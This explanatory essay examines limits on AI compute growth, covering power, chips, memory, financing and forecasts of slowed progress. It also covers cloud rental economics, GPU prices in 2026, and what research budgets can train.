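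The chip analyst Dylan Patel doesn't expect power to be the limit. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary of his views, he thinks the United States can add 20 GW a year with gas turbines, restarted nuclear plants and grid upgrades. In Epoch AI's central projection, the capacity of American data centres grows from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, or about 8 GW a year. Much of the disagreement about whether power will run short first is about how quickly it can be added.

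The cost of power supports Patel's side. Epoch AI expected the infrastructure to power a large training run to cost about 40% as much as the GPUs, so a developer that can afford the chips can probably afford its own gas or solar plants too. These plants take three to five years from the decision to build, so the need for power delays growth more than it limits it. A company that wants 10 GW in 2030 has to commit to it by about 2027.

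### Chips and packaging

Making an accelerator takes two main steps. Manufacturers first print the processor's circuits onto a disc of silicon, then join the processor and its memory on a common base with thousands of tiny connections. This second step, called *advanced packaging*, was a minor part of the business until demand for AI took off and manufacturers had to expand it quickly. In 2024 Epoch AI identified packaging and memory, rather than the printing of processors, as the current limits on chip production. Patel also worries about the supply of processors, because nearly all the most advanced ones come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

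Production has still grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The total computing power it shipped doubled. Most of that growth came from making more chips, and the rest from making each chip about 1.2 times as powerful.

On Epoch AI's assumptions, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 22 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than all the AI computing power manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year after that, it would reach about 780 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2029, and the run would need 3% of that stock.

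But a stock that size would strain the power supply. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.1 kilowatts of capacity for each H100 equivalent. If efficiency improves by 28% a year, as Epoch AI assumed, 780 million H100 equivalents would need more than 300 GW. The United States generated 477 GW on average in 2023, for all purposes. So there is probably enough power for one very large training run, but not for the whole industry to keep growing at its current rate until 2030.

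### High-bandwidth memory

To generate each token of an answer, a language model has to read its parameters from memory, along with intermediate results saved from processing the conversation so far. Accelerators store both in *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can move quickly.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can move 576,000 gigabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes a little under a thousandth of a second. If 100 people each want an answer of 1,000 tokens, the rack can serve them together and share each pass. Moving the data still takes about 0.9 seconds in all, while the arithmetic for writing the answers takes about 0.05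 seconds. The processors spend most of that time waiting for data, although they can use some of it to process the next group's questions.

Memory could limit AI in two ways. Chips may have too little bandwidth, as in this example, or factories may make too little HBM for manufacturers to build as many accelerators as they want. The first problem has been easing. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total bandwidth of the world's AI chips was growing 4.1-fold a year and their total arithmetic speed 3.4-fold. As for the second, Patel forecasts an enormous memory shortage that will hold back AI more than power does. Epoch AI's figures can't show whether he is right, because they cover only accelerators that were built.

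Demand for answers is growing faster than either. Google and the wider industry have each been processing about ten times as many tokens every year as the year before. Epoch AI estimates that the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6 if the requests were short, but only 500 million if they were as long as those of AI agents that write software. It estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. For short requests, supply was at least five times demand, but that surplus would disappear in about 18 months at these growth rates. For long requests, there may already be a shortage.

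The price of renting a GPU has risen about 30% this year, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers experience the shortage as usage limits. An expert interviewed in *Scientific American*'s *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that a subscriber who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much but still pays the same $20 a month. The shortage also affects research, since a chip that is answering customers can't train a model or run an experiment. Epoch AI estimates that serving customers, training models and running experiments each took about a third of AI's electricity before the latest surge in demand.

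### Money

Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI. Chips provide about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so adding 2.5 times as much computing every year means spending nearly twice as much. Three more years of that growth would raise annual spending to about $7 trillion.

The companies that pay for most of the growth in compute are reaching the limit of what they can fund from their operations. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings.

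AI developers can postpone the problem by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the total at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's, and continuing to quadruple it would require total spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun speeding up the whole economy dramatically.

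Lenders seem willing to finance more compute for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had announced the plan when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this. Most of the protected lenders accepted 5.75% interest, while the unprotected ones, who are also last in line for repayment, wanted 8.5%. Google gave similar support to loans for five data centres totalling 1.43 GW. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on compute in the near term.

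The evidence comes from one company in a boom, and the guarantees come from suppliers that profit when Anthropic buys more. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose sales at the same time that it had to pay the lenders. So these deals show that capital is available while revenue is rising fast, but they provide little evidence of what would happen if growth fell short of expectations.

The Information presents the opposite view, that capital has become the primary bottleneck, in an article accompanying a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies borrow to buy chips and rent them out, so they may find it harder to raise money than Anthropic, which has Google and Broadcom's backing. The article cites Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the $7 trillion would pay for 140 GW in one year, seven times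 what Patel thinks the United States can add.

If spending stopped rising, the supply of compute would still grow for years, though much more slowly. Suppose the stock tripled last year and the industry keeps spending the same amount each year on chips that improve by 30% a year. If no chips wear out, the stock grows by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third.

### A forecast that came too early

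CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *AI and Compute* (2022) that the growth of training compute couldn't last long and might already be slowing, because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused data congestion between processors. CSET thought developers almost certainly couldn't overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the growth of the previous decade.

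CSET started from a 2020 model that used 600,000 times as much compute as a 2012 model, which implies growth of about 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a range of 4 to 6, so growth hardly slowed from CSET's starting rate. CSET's forecast of a slowdown looks more accurate when compared with OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than 11-fold growth a year, but that pace had ended before CSET wrote. Since early 2025, the leading developers have disclosed too little for anyone to be sure of the trend.

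Cost mattered less than CSET expected because investors kept paying. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Chips ran short, as prices and waiting lists showed, but manufacturers increased output so fast that the shortage didn't stop growth.

Data congestion is the most interesting constraint, since money alone can't remove it. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and passed 300,000 H100 equivalents in 2025. Engineers have evidently learned to manage far more processors than in 2022, but they may have only postponed the problem. Another Epoch AI study, summarised by the Longterm Wiki, finds that on current hardware, training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP become inefficient because moving data takes longer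 than the arithmetic. That is 40 times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known run. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from mid-2025, it would reach this threshold in late 2027.

### Are the chips themselves nearly finished?

In December 2025, Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that GPUs would no longer improve in any way that matters, and that AI had one or perhaps two years of scaling left.

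Dettmers's argument starts with the movement of data. A processor can't use numbers until they reach it, and they take longer to arrive from farther away. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with this movement, so memory already takes up almost all of a modern chip. Dettmers thinks performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expects the gains from better ways of connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

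He then argues that steady progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources. While GPUs improved exponentially, developers could get that progress for roughly steady spending. Without better GPUs, their spending has to grow exponentially, which soon becomes impossible.

This second step doesn't fit the history of AI spending. Developers' costs were never steady, and in the years after AlexNet, budgets for the largest runs grew far faster than price-performance. Better chips also account for only a small part of recent growth in compute. If a developer's compute quadruples in a year and chips give 30% more compute per dollar, its spending has roughly tripled. Without better chips, the same spending would still roughly triple its compute. Dettmers may be right that scaling has only a few years left, but the reason would be limits on money and power rather than the end of better GPUs.

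Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied within days that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his case. Training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's reach only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and models often use less than 10% when answering questions. Better software and 4-bit training could recover much of the rest. He adds that existing models understate what current hardware can do, because developers trained them on older hardware and had not yet made full use of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs.

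Fu is a vice president at Together AI, which sells computing power, and the company published this summary, so both have a commercial interest in the conclusion. The low utilisation is real, since Denain and Wu assume similar figures, but developers can fix it only once. Going from 20% to 60% would triple the useful compute, equal to about ten months of growth at fourfold a year.

Software also can't use all the idle capacity. In the Kimi example, the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle because data arrives too slowly from memory, which is the problem Dettmers describes. Some software helps with this, such as *speculative decoding*, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in a single pass. This can triple the speed of text generation when memory is the limit.

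Dettmers and Fu debated in person on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Evidence since then seems to favor Fu somewhat. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the arithmetic speed of its chips grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic speed now yields about 1.8 times as much work. But Dettmers had allowed for gains from better racks until 2027, so his deadline hasn't passed.

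### What would a slowdown do to AI progress?

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast how slower growth in compute would affect what AI can do. They use METR's *time horizon*, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady rate.

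Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(A \times C) \qquad\qquad \dot{A} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, with *C* for training compute and *A* for algorithmic efficiency. The second equation is the model of discovery from the previous section, with experiment compute *E* as the only input. Here *β* stands for 1 − *φ*, so a higher *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* soon settles at *λ*/*β* times that of *E*. If *g* stands for a growth rate and *ε* for the percentage rise in the time horizon when effective compute rises by 1%, then

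$$g_Y = \varepsilon \left( g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E \right)$$

Whitfill and colleagues next assume that training and experiment compute grow at the same rate *g*, as they would if a company always divided its compute in the same proportions. The equation becomes

$$g_Y = \varepsilon \left( 1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \right) g$$

The terms multiplying *g* are constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Slower growth in compute limits the size of models and also slows the discovery of better methods.

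Their estimates are 0.454 for *ε* and 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon grows 3.4-fold and doubles every seven months, close to METR's trend. If compute growth halved, meaning half as many doublings a year, compute would grow twofold a year and the time horizon would take 14 months to double.

The model leaves out researchers, but Whitfill and colleagues add them in an appendix, giving them about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research. They find that halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. Adding researchers changes little because they contribute only to better methods, not to the size of training runs, and because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, while compute has grown fourfold. Staff growth therefore accounts for about a seventh of the total growth,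 and a compute slowdown reduces the rest.

One forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending plans, reported by The Information in September 2025, under which compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. In this forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI would reach them later, after more years of slow growth.

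The estimate of *ε* comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which methods stay the same and only compute varies. The time horizon rises with compute at a similar rate in both, but the gains seem to level off for the largest models. If this leveling off is real, the delays get much longer, with the delay for week-long tasks, for example, going from two years to seven.

The forecast could be too pessimistic. Its biggest assumption is that compute, rather than labour, limits research, which rules out a software-only intelligence explosion from the start. If AI systems took over research and their effective numbers grew tenfold a year, labour would supply almost half of the growth in the same appendix model, and halving the growth of compute would reduce that growth by only about 28%. OpenAI could also spend more than it planned in 2025.

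Training and experiment compute may also grow at different rates, as happened with GPT-5. If compute for final training runs stopped growing while experiment compute continued to quadruple, the model predicts that the time horizon would grow only 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold.

Recent data also don't fit well with strict proportionality. The time horizon has lately doubled about every four months instead of seven. Under the model, that would require compute growth to have risen from fourfold to about elevenfold a year, but OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. The sixfold jump in new chips in 2023 may have taken a while to affect finished models. If that delay doesn't explain the faster doubling, something other than the amount of compute has been speeding AI up, such as better training after the main run or help from AI itself. A hardware slowdown would then delay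 AI progress less than the model predicts.

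## How does cloud computing work, and what did it change for AI?

Most AI developers rent their chips. A researcher who can rent a thousand machines within minutes may have less need for each machine to get faster. How much less depends on how providers share their machines among customers, what they charge, and what kind of job the researcher wants to run.

### What makes a rented computer a cloud

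The usual definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, list five characteristics:

- *On-demand self-service*: customers get computing time or storage when they want it, without negotiating with anyone at the provider.
- *Broad network access*: they reach it over a network from ordinary devices.
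- *Resource pooling*: the provider serves many customers from one stock of machines and reassigns them as demand changes.
- *Rapid elasticity*: customers can take more or give some back quickly, so the supply often looks unlimited to them.
- *Measured service*: the provider meters what each customer uses, and normally charges for that.

Companies had tried to sell computing this way before. Armbrust, Fox and colleagues (2009) describe one attempt in *Above the Clouds*, an influential early analysis from the University of California, Berkeley. In 2000 and 2001, Intel Computing Services required customers to negotiate a contract and commit to more than an hour at a time. Armbrust and colleagues think such services failed because each did not offer at least one of three things: a seemingly endless supply of computing, use without an advance commitment, and payment for short periods.

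Pooling relies on *virtual machines*. Software divides one physical computer into several that each behave like a separate machine with its own operating system, so strangers can share the hardware. The separation isn't perfect. When Armbrust and colleagues tested 75 virtual machines on Amazon's cloud, memory speed varied by less than 4%, but disk write speed varied by more than 16% because virtual machines were competing for the same disks.

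The saving is possible because customers rarely all need machines at once. Suppose 100 laboratories each need one machine for a tenth of the time, at random hours. If each laboratory buys its own, the 100 machines sit idle 90% of the time. If they share, they need 10 machines on average, and 20 are enough in all but about one hour in a thousand. Armbrust and colleagues cite estimates of similar waste in real data centres, which used only 5 to 20% of their servers' capacity because owners had to buy enough for the busiest moments, when demand was 2 to 10 times the average.

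Sharing saves nothing if the laboratories all want their machines in the same week, for example before a conference deadline, because they then need all 100.

### Three ways to rent

A customer who rents *on demand* pays a posted hourly price and can stop at any time. *Reserved* capacity costs less per hour, but the customer commits to months or years and pays whether or not the machines are busy. *Interruptible* capacity, also called spot capacity, is the provider's spare capacity. It is usually cheap because the provider can take it back at short notice.

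SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that providers keep on-demand GPU prices fixed for long periods, so the share of machines already rented is a better guide to demand than the price. It also reports that most GPU rental is under contracts of six months or longer, at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, sells price data and helps arrange some of these deals, so it knows the market well but has an interest in it.

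Even interruptible capacity gets expensive when demand is high. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible use of a B200, one of Nvidia's newer GPUs, on Amazon's cloud.

### A thousand machines for an hour

The most important economic point in *Above the Clouds* is that renting 1,000 machines for one hour costs the same as renting one machine for 1,000 hours. Someone who rents can therefore get a result in an hour that would take six weeks on a single machine they owned.

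In 2008, Peter Harkins, an engineer at *The Washington Post*, used cloud computing to convert 17,481 pages of Hillary Clinton's travel documents into a more easily searchable form for readers. He rented 200 machines, used 1,407 hours of computing, and finished within nine hours of the documents' release. At Amazon's basic price of 10 cents an hour, the computing would have cost about $141.

This works only if the job splits into parts that don't need each other's results, as 17,481 separate pages do. The data also have to reach the machines. Armbrust and colleagues imagine a biology laboratory whose own computers take 50 hours to process the 500 gigabytes from each experiment. A thousand rented machines would take one hour, but sending the data over the laboratory's internet connection would take 55 hours. Sending a disk by courier instead would reduce the total to about 20 hours.

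Much AI research can be divided into independent experiments. A researcher can test 100 settings of a small model by running 100 short training runs at the same time, because none depends on another. Barnett found that a team with eight H100s could have developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, and almost any research group can afford to rent that much hardware. Renting also shortens the wait between having an idea and knowing whether it works, which may matter more to a researcher than the money saved.

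### From web servers to accelerators

Amazon, Google and Microsoft built their first large data centres for their own websites, not to rent out, and found that larger data centres had lower unit costs. Armbrust and colleagues compare a data centre of about 1,000 servers with one of about 50,000, using estimates from 2006. In the larger one, network capacity cost a seventh as much per unit and storage less than a fifth as much, and one administrator could look after more than 1,000 servers instead of about 140. A company with those costs could rent out computing for less than a medium-sized firm spent on its own machines and still make a profit.

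Amazon started renting computers by the hour in 2006 through its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) service. Customers needed only a credit card, and a new virtual machine was ready in two to five minutes. The machines ran on ordinary processors, suited to websites and office work. In 2010 Amazon added machines with GPUs, and in 2018 Google began renting its TPUs to outside customers. More recently, companies such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, known in the industry as *neoclouds*, have built businesses renting out almost nothing but accelerators.

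The cloud had little to do with the start of the deep-learning boom. AlexNet's creators trained it in 2012 on two gaming cards, although Amazon had been renting out GPUs since 2010. Anyone who could afford a good home computer could have bought the same hardware. Renting became important later in the decade, when serious experiments needed dozens or hundreds of accelerators and few universities or new companies could buy that many.

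Armbrust and colleagues compared the shift to cloud computing with an earlier change in the chip industry. Chip companies once had to own a factory, and by 2009 a production line cost more than $3 billion. Firms such as TSMC began making chips for others, which let Nvidia succeed by designing chips without owning a factory. Armbrust and colleagues expected the cloud to let software companies succeed without owning data centres, and a handful of providers to own most of them. Both predictions fit today's AI developers quite well. The comparison is less encouraging about supply, because designing chips without a factory did not increase the number of factories, and Nvidia now has to compete for TSMC's output.

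### Is it cheaper to rent or to own?

An H100 card cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, not counting the server, according to Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs. Suppose a developer pays $30,000 for the card and $7,000 for its share of a server and network, then spends $2,000 a year on power and hosting. The $7,000 and $2,000 figures are rough assumptions. Over four years, or 35,040 hours, the total is $45,000. Each hour of use costs $1.28 if the card is busy the whole time and $5.14 if it is busy a quarter of the time.

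Renting is cheaper if the developer would use the chip for less than this share of the time:

$$u^{*} = \frac{\text{total cost of owning}}{\text{hours owned} \times \text{hourly rent}}$$

At the end of November 2026, an H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, renting is cheaper than owning if the chip is in use less than 44% of the time. But prices depend heavily on the provider. Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, and at that price the break-even point falls to 29%. Google listed the H100 at about $11.06 an hour in July, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), which puts the break-even point at 12%. SemiAnalysis warns that large customers may not pay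 these posted prices.

The cost of owning chips is also uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how long they will stay useful. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, describes a dispute over whether companies should expect a chip to last about three years or longer than that. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost per hour at full use | Renting at $2.95 is cheaper below |
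|---|---|---|
| Four years of use, as above | $1.28 | 44% |
| Four years, with the purchase financed at 10% interest | $1.56 | 53% |
| The chip is worthless after three years | $1.64 | 55% |
| The chip lasts six years | $0.93 | 32% |

A customer on a contract also pays for idle hours, which changes the comparison with owning. SemiAnalysis put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, or about $20,600 for the year. After two years and three months of renewing at that price, a developer would have spent more than the $45,000 cost of owning.

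Buying can be much less attractive elsewhere. In September, *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, from SMM, which tracks Chinese market prices, reported that a seller in China wanted 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 machine that rents there for at most 85,000 yuan a month. The price equals at least 40 months of rent, before electricity. The same calculation gives about 17 months with the American figures above. SMM cautions that one quote doesn't establish a market price.

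Estimates of a model's training cost also depend on whether the chips are treated as owned or rented. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, by Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024), estimates the cost both ways. One method adds the cost of electricity to the cost of the share of the hardware's useful life that the run used. The other multiplies the chip-hours by a cloud rental price, and it tends to give a higher figure because rent also covers the provider's profit and idle machines. DeepSeek-V3's final run took 2.8 million GPU-hours. If its chips cost as much as the H100 in the example, the run cost about $3.6 million at the owner's full-time rate and $8.3 million at the rental price of November 2026.

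Most leading developers rent their chips, even though they keep them busy day and night and, on these numbers, ought to own them. To own 100,000 chips this year, a developer would need several billion dollars at once, a building, a power supply and people who know how to run it all. A provider that already has these things can charge a lot for them. SemiAnalysis estimates that neoclouds typically earn a yearly return of 10 to 20% on their largest deals.

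### Rental prices since 2023

Customers faced a shortage of GPUs in 2023 and 2024. Cloud providers then bought so many that by 2025 they were competing for customers to rent them, and the price of renting an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025. Most people expected the price to keep falling as Nvidia delivered its newer Blackwell chips, which do the same computation for less money.

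Instead it rose almost 40% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to demand for AI agents. Rising memory prices also made new servers so expensive that some providers postponed buying them. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or H200s left, even for a customer who wanted only 64. Some customers were subletting parts of their clusters, and some owners of old H100s were renewing contracts at the rates they had charged two or three years earlier.

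The rise continued through the year. *Какая амортизация GPU?* reports that Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU prices, put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed rentals from neoclouds and a median of $3.53 for advertised on-demand prices. These measures cover different kinds of rental, so switching from one to the other could easily produce a false trend.

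Another price tracker, Ornn Data, found that H100 prices fell about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), also from ixbt.com. SemiAnalysis, however, found that one-year contract prices rose in the same months, possibly because posted prices often lag the contract market, as SemiAnalysis has observed. Reports of the later increase also differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* says the H100's price had risen 35% since January by October, while the ixbt.com article says 54%, though both cite Ornn's data through the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The 54% figure may instead compare the price with what a steadily ageing chip should cost.

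No one disputes that the rental price rose. The 10²⁴ FLOP training run from the first section costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour, but more than $3 million at the late November price. Customers who rented the same chip for the same work therefore paid more, even though the price-performance of new chips kept improving.

Rental prices for newer chips have risen even faster. In late November, EconoTimes put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the H200 at $6.88. An H200 has the same processor as an H100 but more and faster memory, so renters were apparently paying more than twice the H100's price just to get the better memory. That fits the earlier evidence that memory often limits how fast a model can answer. However, EconoTimes doesn't identify the index behind these prices, and its H200 price jumped almost 15% in one week.

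Better software may be part of the reason old chips have kept their value. *Какая амортизация GPU?* suggests that more efficient models get more work out of the same hardware, which makes an hour on an old GPU worth more. If so, hardware and software are economic complements here, and progress in software raised demand for chips rather than making up for the lack of them.

### Why the largest training runs are different

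A large training run cannot use just any thousand machines, because its chips have to exchange results at each of many thousands of steps. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the training examples. In each step, every chip calculates how it would change the weights, and all the chips have to combine their results before any of them can start the next step. Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers also divide the model itself, which adds more messages within each step.

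Suppose each chip is responsible for two billion weights, stores each change in 16 bits, and takes five seconds to do the arithmetic. It then has to exchange four gigabytes at every step.

| Connection | Time to send four gigabytes | Share of time the chip is calculating |
|---|---|---|
| Internet link at 20 megabits per second | 27 minutes | 0.3% |
| Data-centre link at 1 gigabit per second | 32 seconds | 14% |
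| Fast link at 400 gigabits per second | 0.08 seconds | 98% |

Real systems save time by sending some results while still calculating others, but lose time because combining the results takes more than one transfer. The first two rows still show why ordinary cloud machines were useless for this. The second row shows the kind of connection that Armbrust and colleagues found throughout cloud data centres in 2009. They gave slow networks as one reason few scientists used the cloud. Another was that many scientific programs need all their parts to run at the same time, which virtual machines could not guarantee.

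A slow or broken chip also holds up all the others. Meta's cluster of 16,000 H100s would fill 2,000 eight-GPU servers. If each server failed once in five years, the cluster would still have about one failure a day. Developers therefore save the state of the run regularly and restart from the last copy after a failure. Interruptible capacity makes the problem much worse because the run also stops whenever the provider takes back a machine.

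A developer needs thousands of chips close together, connected by fast links and all available for the same months. Cloud providers now offer this. Amazon's H100 and H200 machines, for example, can work together in clusters of up to 20,000 GPUs, according to IntuitionLabs. But it is hard for a provider to keep such a cluster in reserve, because it earns nothing while idle. Some researchers try to avoid needing one by training models on chips connected over the internet.

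The largest developers instead reserve whole clusters years ahead. SemiAnalysis describes four- or five-year contracts for 50 to 100 megawatts or more, enough to power about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The developer often decides how the provider builds the network and storage, and usually rents physical machines rather than virtual ones. Between training runs, it uses the machines for experiments or to serve customers.

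Such a deal has few of the characteristics on NIST's list. The customer negotiates it in person, shares the machines with no one, and can't return them when it has finished. Mell and Grance also allow for a *private cloud*, in which a single organisation has the infrastructure to itself and its own departments are the customers. These clusters are closer to that than to the public cloud Armbrust and colleagues had in mind.

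Armbrust and colleagues argued that the cloud's great advantage was to relieve customers of the risk of misjudging how much computing they would need. They gave the example of Animoto, which went from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days when its service became popular on Facebook, and needed far fewer soon afterwards. An AI developer that signs a five-year contract takes that risk back, because it has to pay for the cluster even if its customers leave or a better chip comes out.

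### Did the cloud make up for slower chips?

In the 2010s many people thought the cloud would make the end of Moore's law fairly harmless. One of them was the technology journalist Wade Roush. In a 2013 column, Roush, in *What Will the End of Moore's Law Mean for Consumers?*, supposed that phones and laptops would never get any faster. Things would still be fine, he wrote, because applications were moving to data centres, and companies could keep adding servers there. He expected wireless networks to be the limit instead. He also thought that smarter computers depended more on data than on speed, and pointed out that IBM's Watson ranked only 94th among supercomputers when it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

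Six years later, the World Economic Forum's *How the future of computing can make or break the AI revolution* observed that people rarely thought of computing as scarce in AI, because it was cheap and easy to rent. But the article warned that the end of Moore's law, the cost of moving data, and the power that large computers use could all slow AI down.

Roush was right about the applications he discussed. Editing a document takes little computing, and one person's document doesn't depend on another's, so a provider can serve twice as many people with twice as many servers. He was also right that adding machines could make up for slower improvement in each machine, as it did for the largest AI training runs after 2012, but somebody still had to pay for the extra machines.

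For people who need an accelerator only occasionally, the cloud made up for slower chips. In the example above, a researcher who uses an H100 a tenth of the time pays $12.84 per hour of use to own it and $2.95 to rent it. Renting cuts the cost by a factor of 4.4, which would take more than five years to achieve through better chips if price-performance improved by 30% a year. This saving can happen only once, and a company that uses its chips all the time doesn't get it.

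Compute also seemed plentiful because AI was still a small user of it. OpenAI estimated that the biggest training runs of 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars, which a large provider could supply without its other customers noticing. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had 10 to 15% of the AI chips in operation, and no provider can keep enough spare machines for a customer of that size. Other big customers also want more chips at the same time and for the same reasons, so providers can no longer rely on one customer needing less when another needs more. In early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers who had on-demand GPUs refused to give them up even after prices rose, because they doubted they could get them back.

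Renting can still lead to more hardware by raising money to buy it. A provider with a five-year contract from a reliable customer can borrow against it and order chips it could not otherwise afford. Nebius borrowed about $775 million in July 2026 against its GPUs and the payments its customers had promised. High rents also give owners a reason to keep old chips running. The A100 is six years old and costs more to rent than it did in January. According to the ixbt.com article on old graphics cards, even the V100, which is almost ten years old, still runs some medium-sized language models. But new chips come from the same few factories, so a provider that outbids others for them adds to the world's total only if the factories make more in response.

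## Who can get the compute that advanced AI needs?

How much compute someone can rent depends first on their budget. At $2.50 an hour, a little less than an H100 cost in late 2026, $100,000 buys 40,000 GPU-hours. If each GPU has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and achieves 40% of it, the total is

$$40{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 6 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is about 120,000 times the compute used to train AlexNet, but only about 1/9,000 of that used to train Grok 4. At the same rates, renting enough compute to train Grok 4 would cost about $870 million, and few providers could supply enough chips in one place.

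### What a research budget buys

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) examines which models a university group could train. The researchers timed a few training steps of well-known models on various GPUs and estimated the length of the full run from those timings. The table gives some of their results, with the cost of renting eight H100s at $2.50 an hour each. Pythia is a family of language models released for research, and RoBERTa is a language model from 2019.

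| Model | Parameters | Days on four A100s | Days on eight H100s | Rent for the H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 3 | 1 | $480 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 18 | 4 | $1,900 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 71 | 15 | $7,200 |
| RoBERTa | 350 million | 100 | 23 | $11,000 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 170 | 32 | $15,400 |

With $100,000, a group could train the largest of these models six times, changing one thing each time. That is enough for a controlled experiment, although on a model far smaller than the ones companies sell. With $1,000, it could repeat the original transformer experiments about 14 times. With $10 million, it could pay for DeepSeek-V3's final training run, but not for all the experiments that came before it.

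Better software allows more training on these budgets. Training the one-billion-parameter Pythia model on four A100s would have taken 41 days with default settings. Khandelwal and colleagues cut this to 18 days by choosing more efficient settings, without changing the model or the amount of training.

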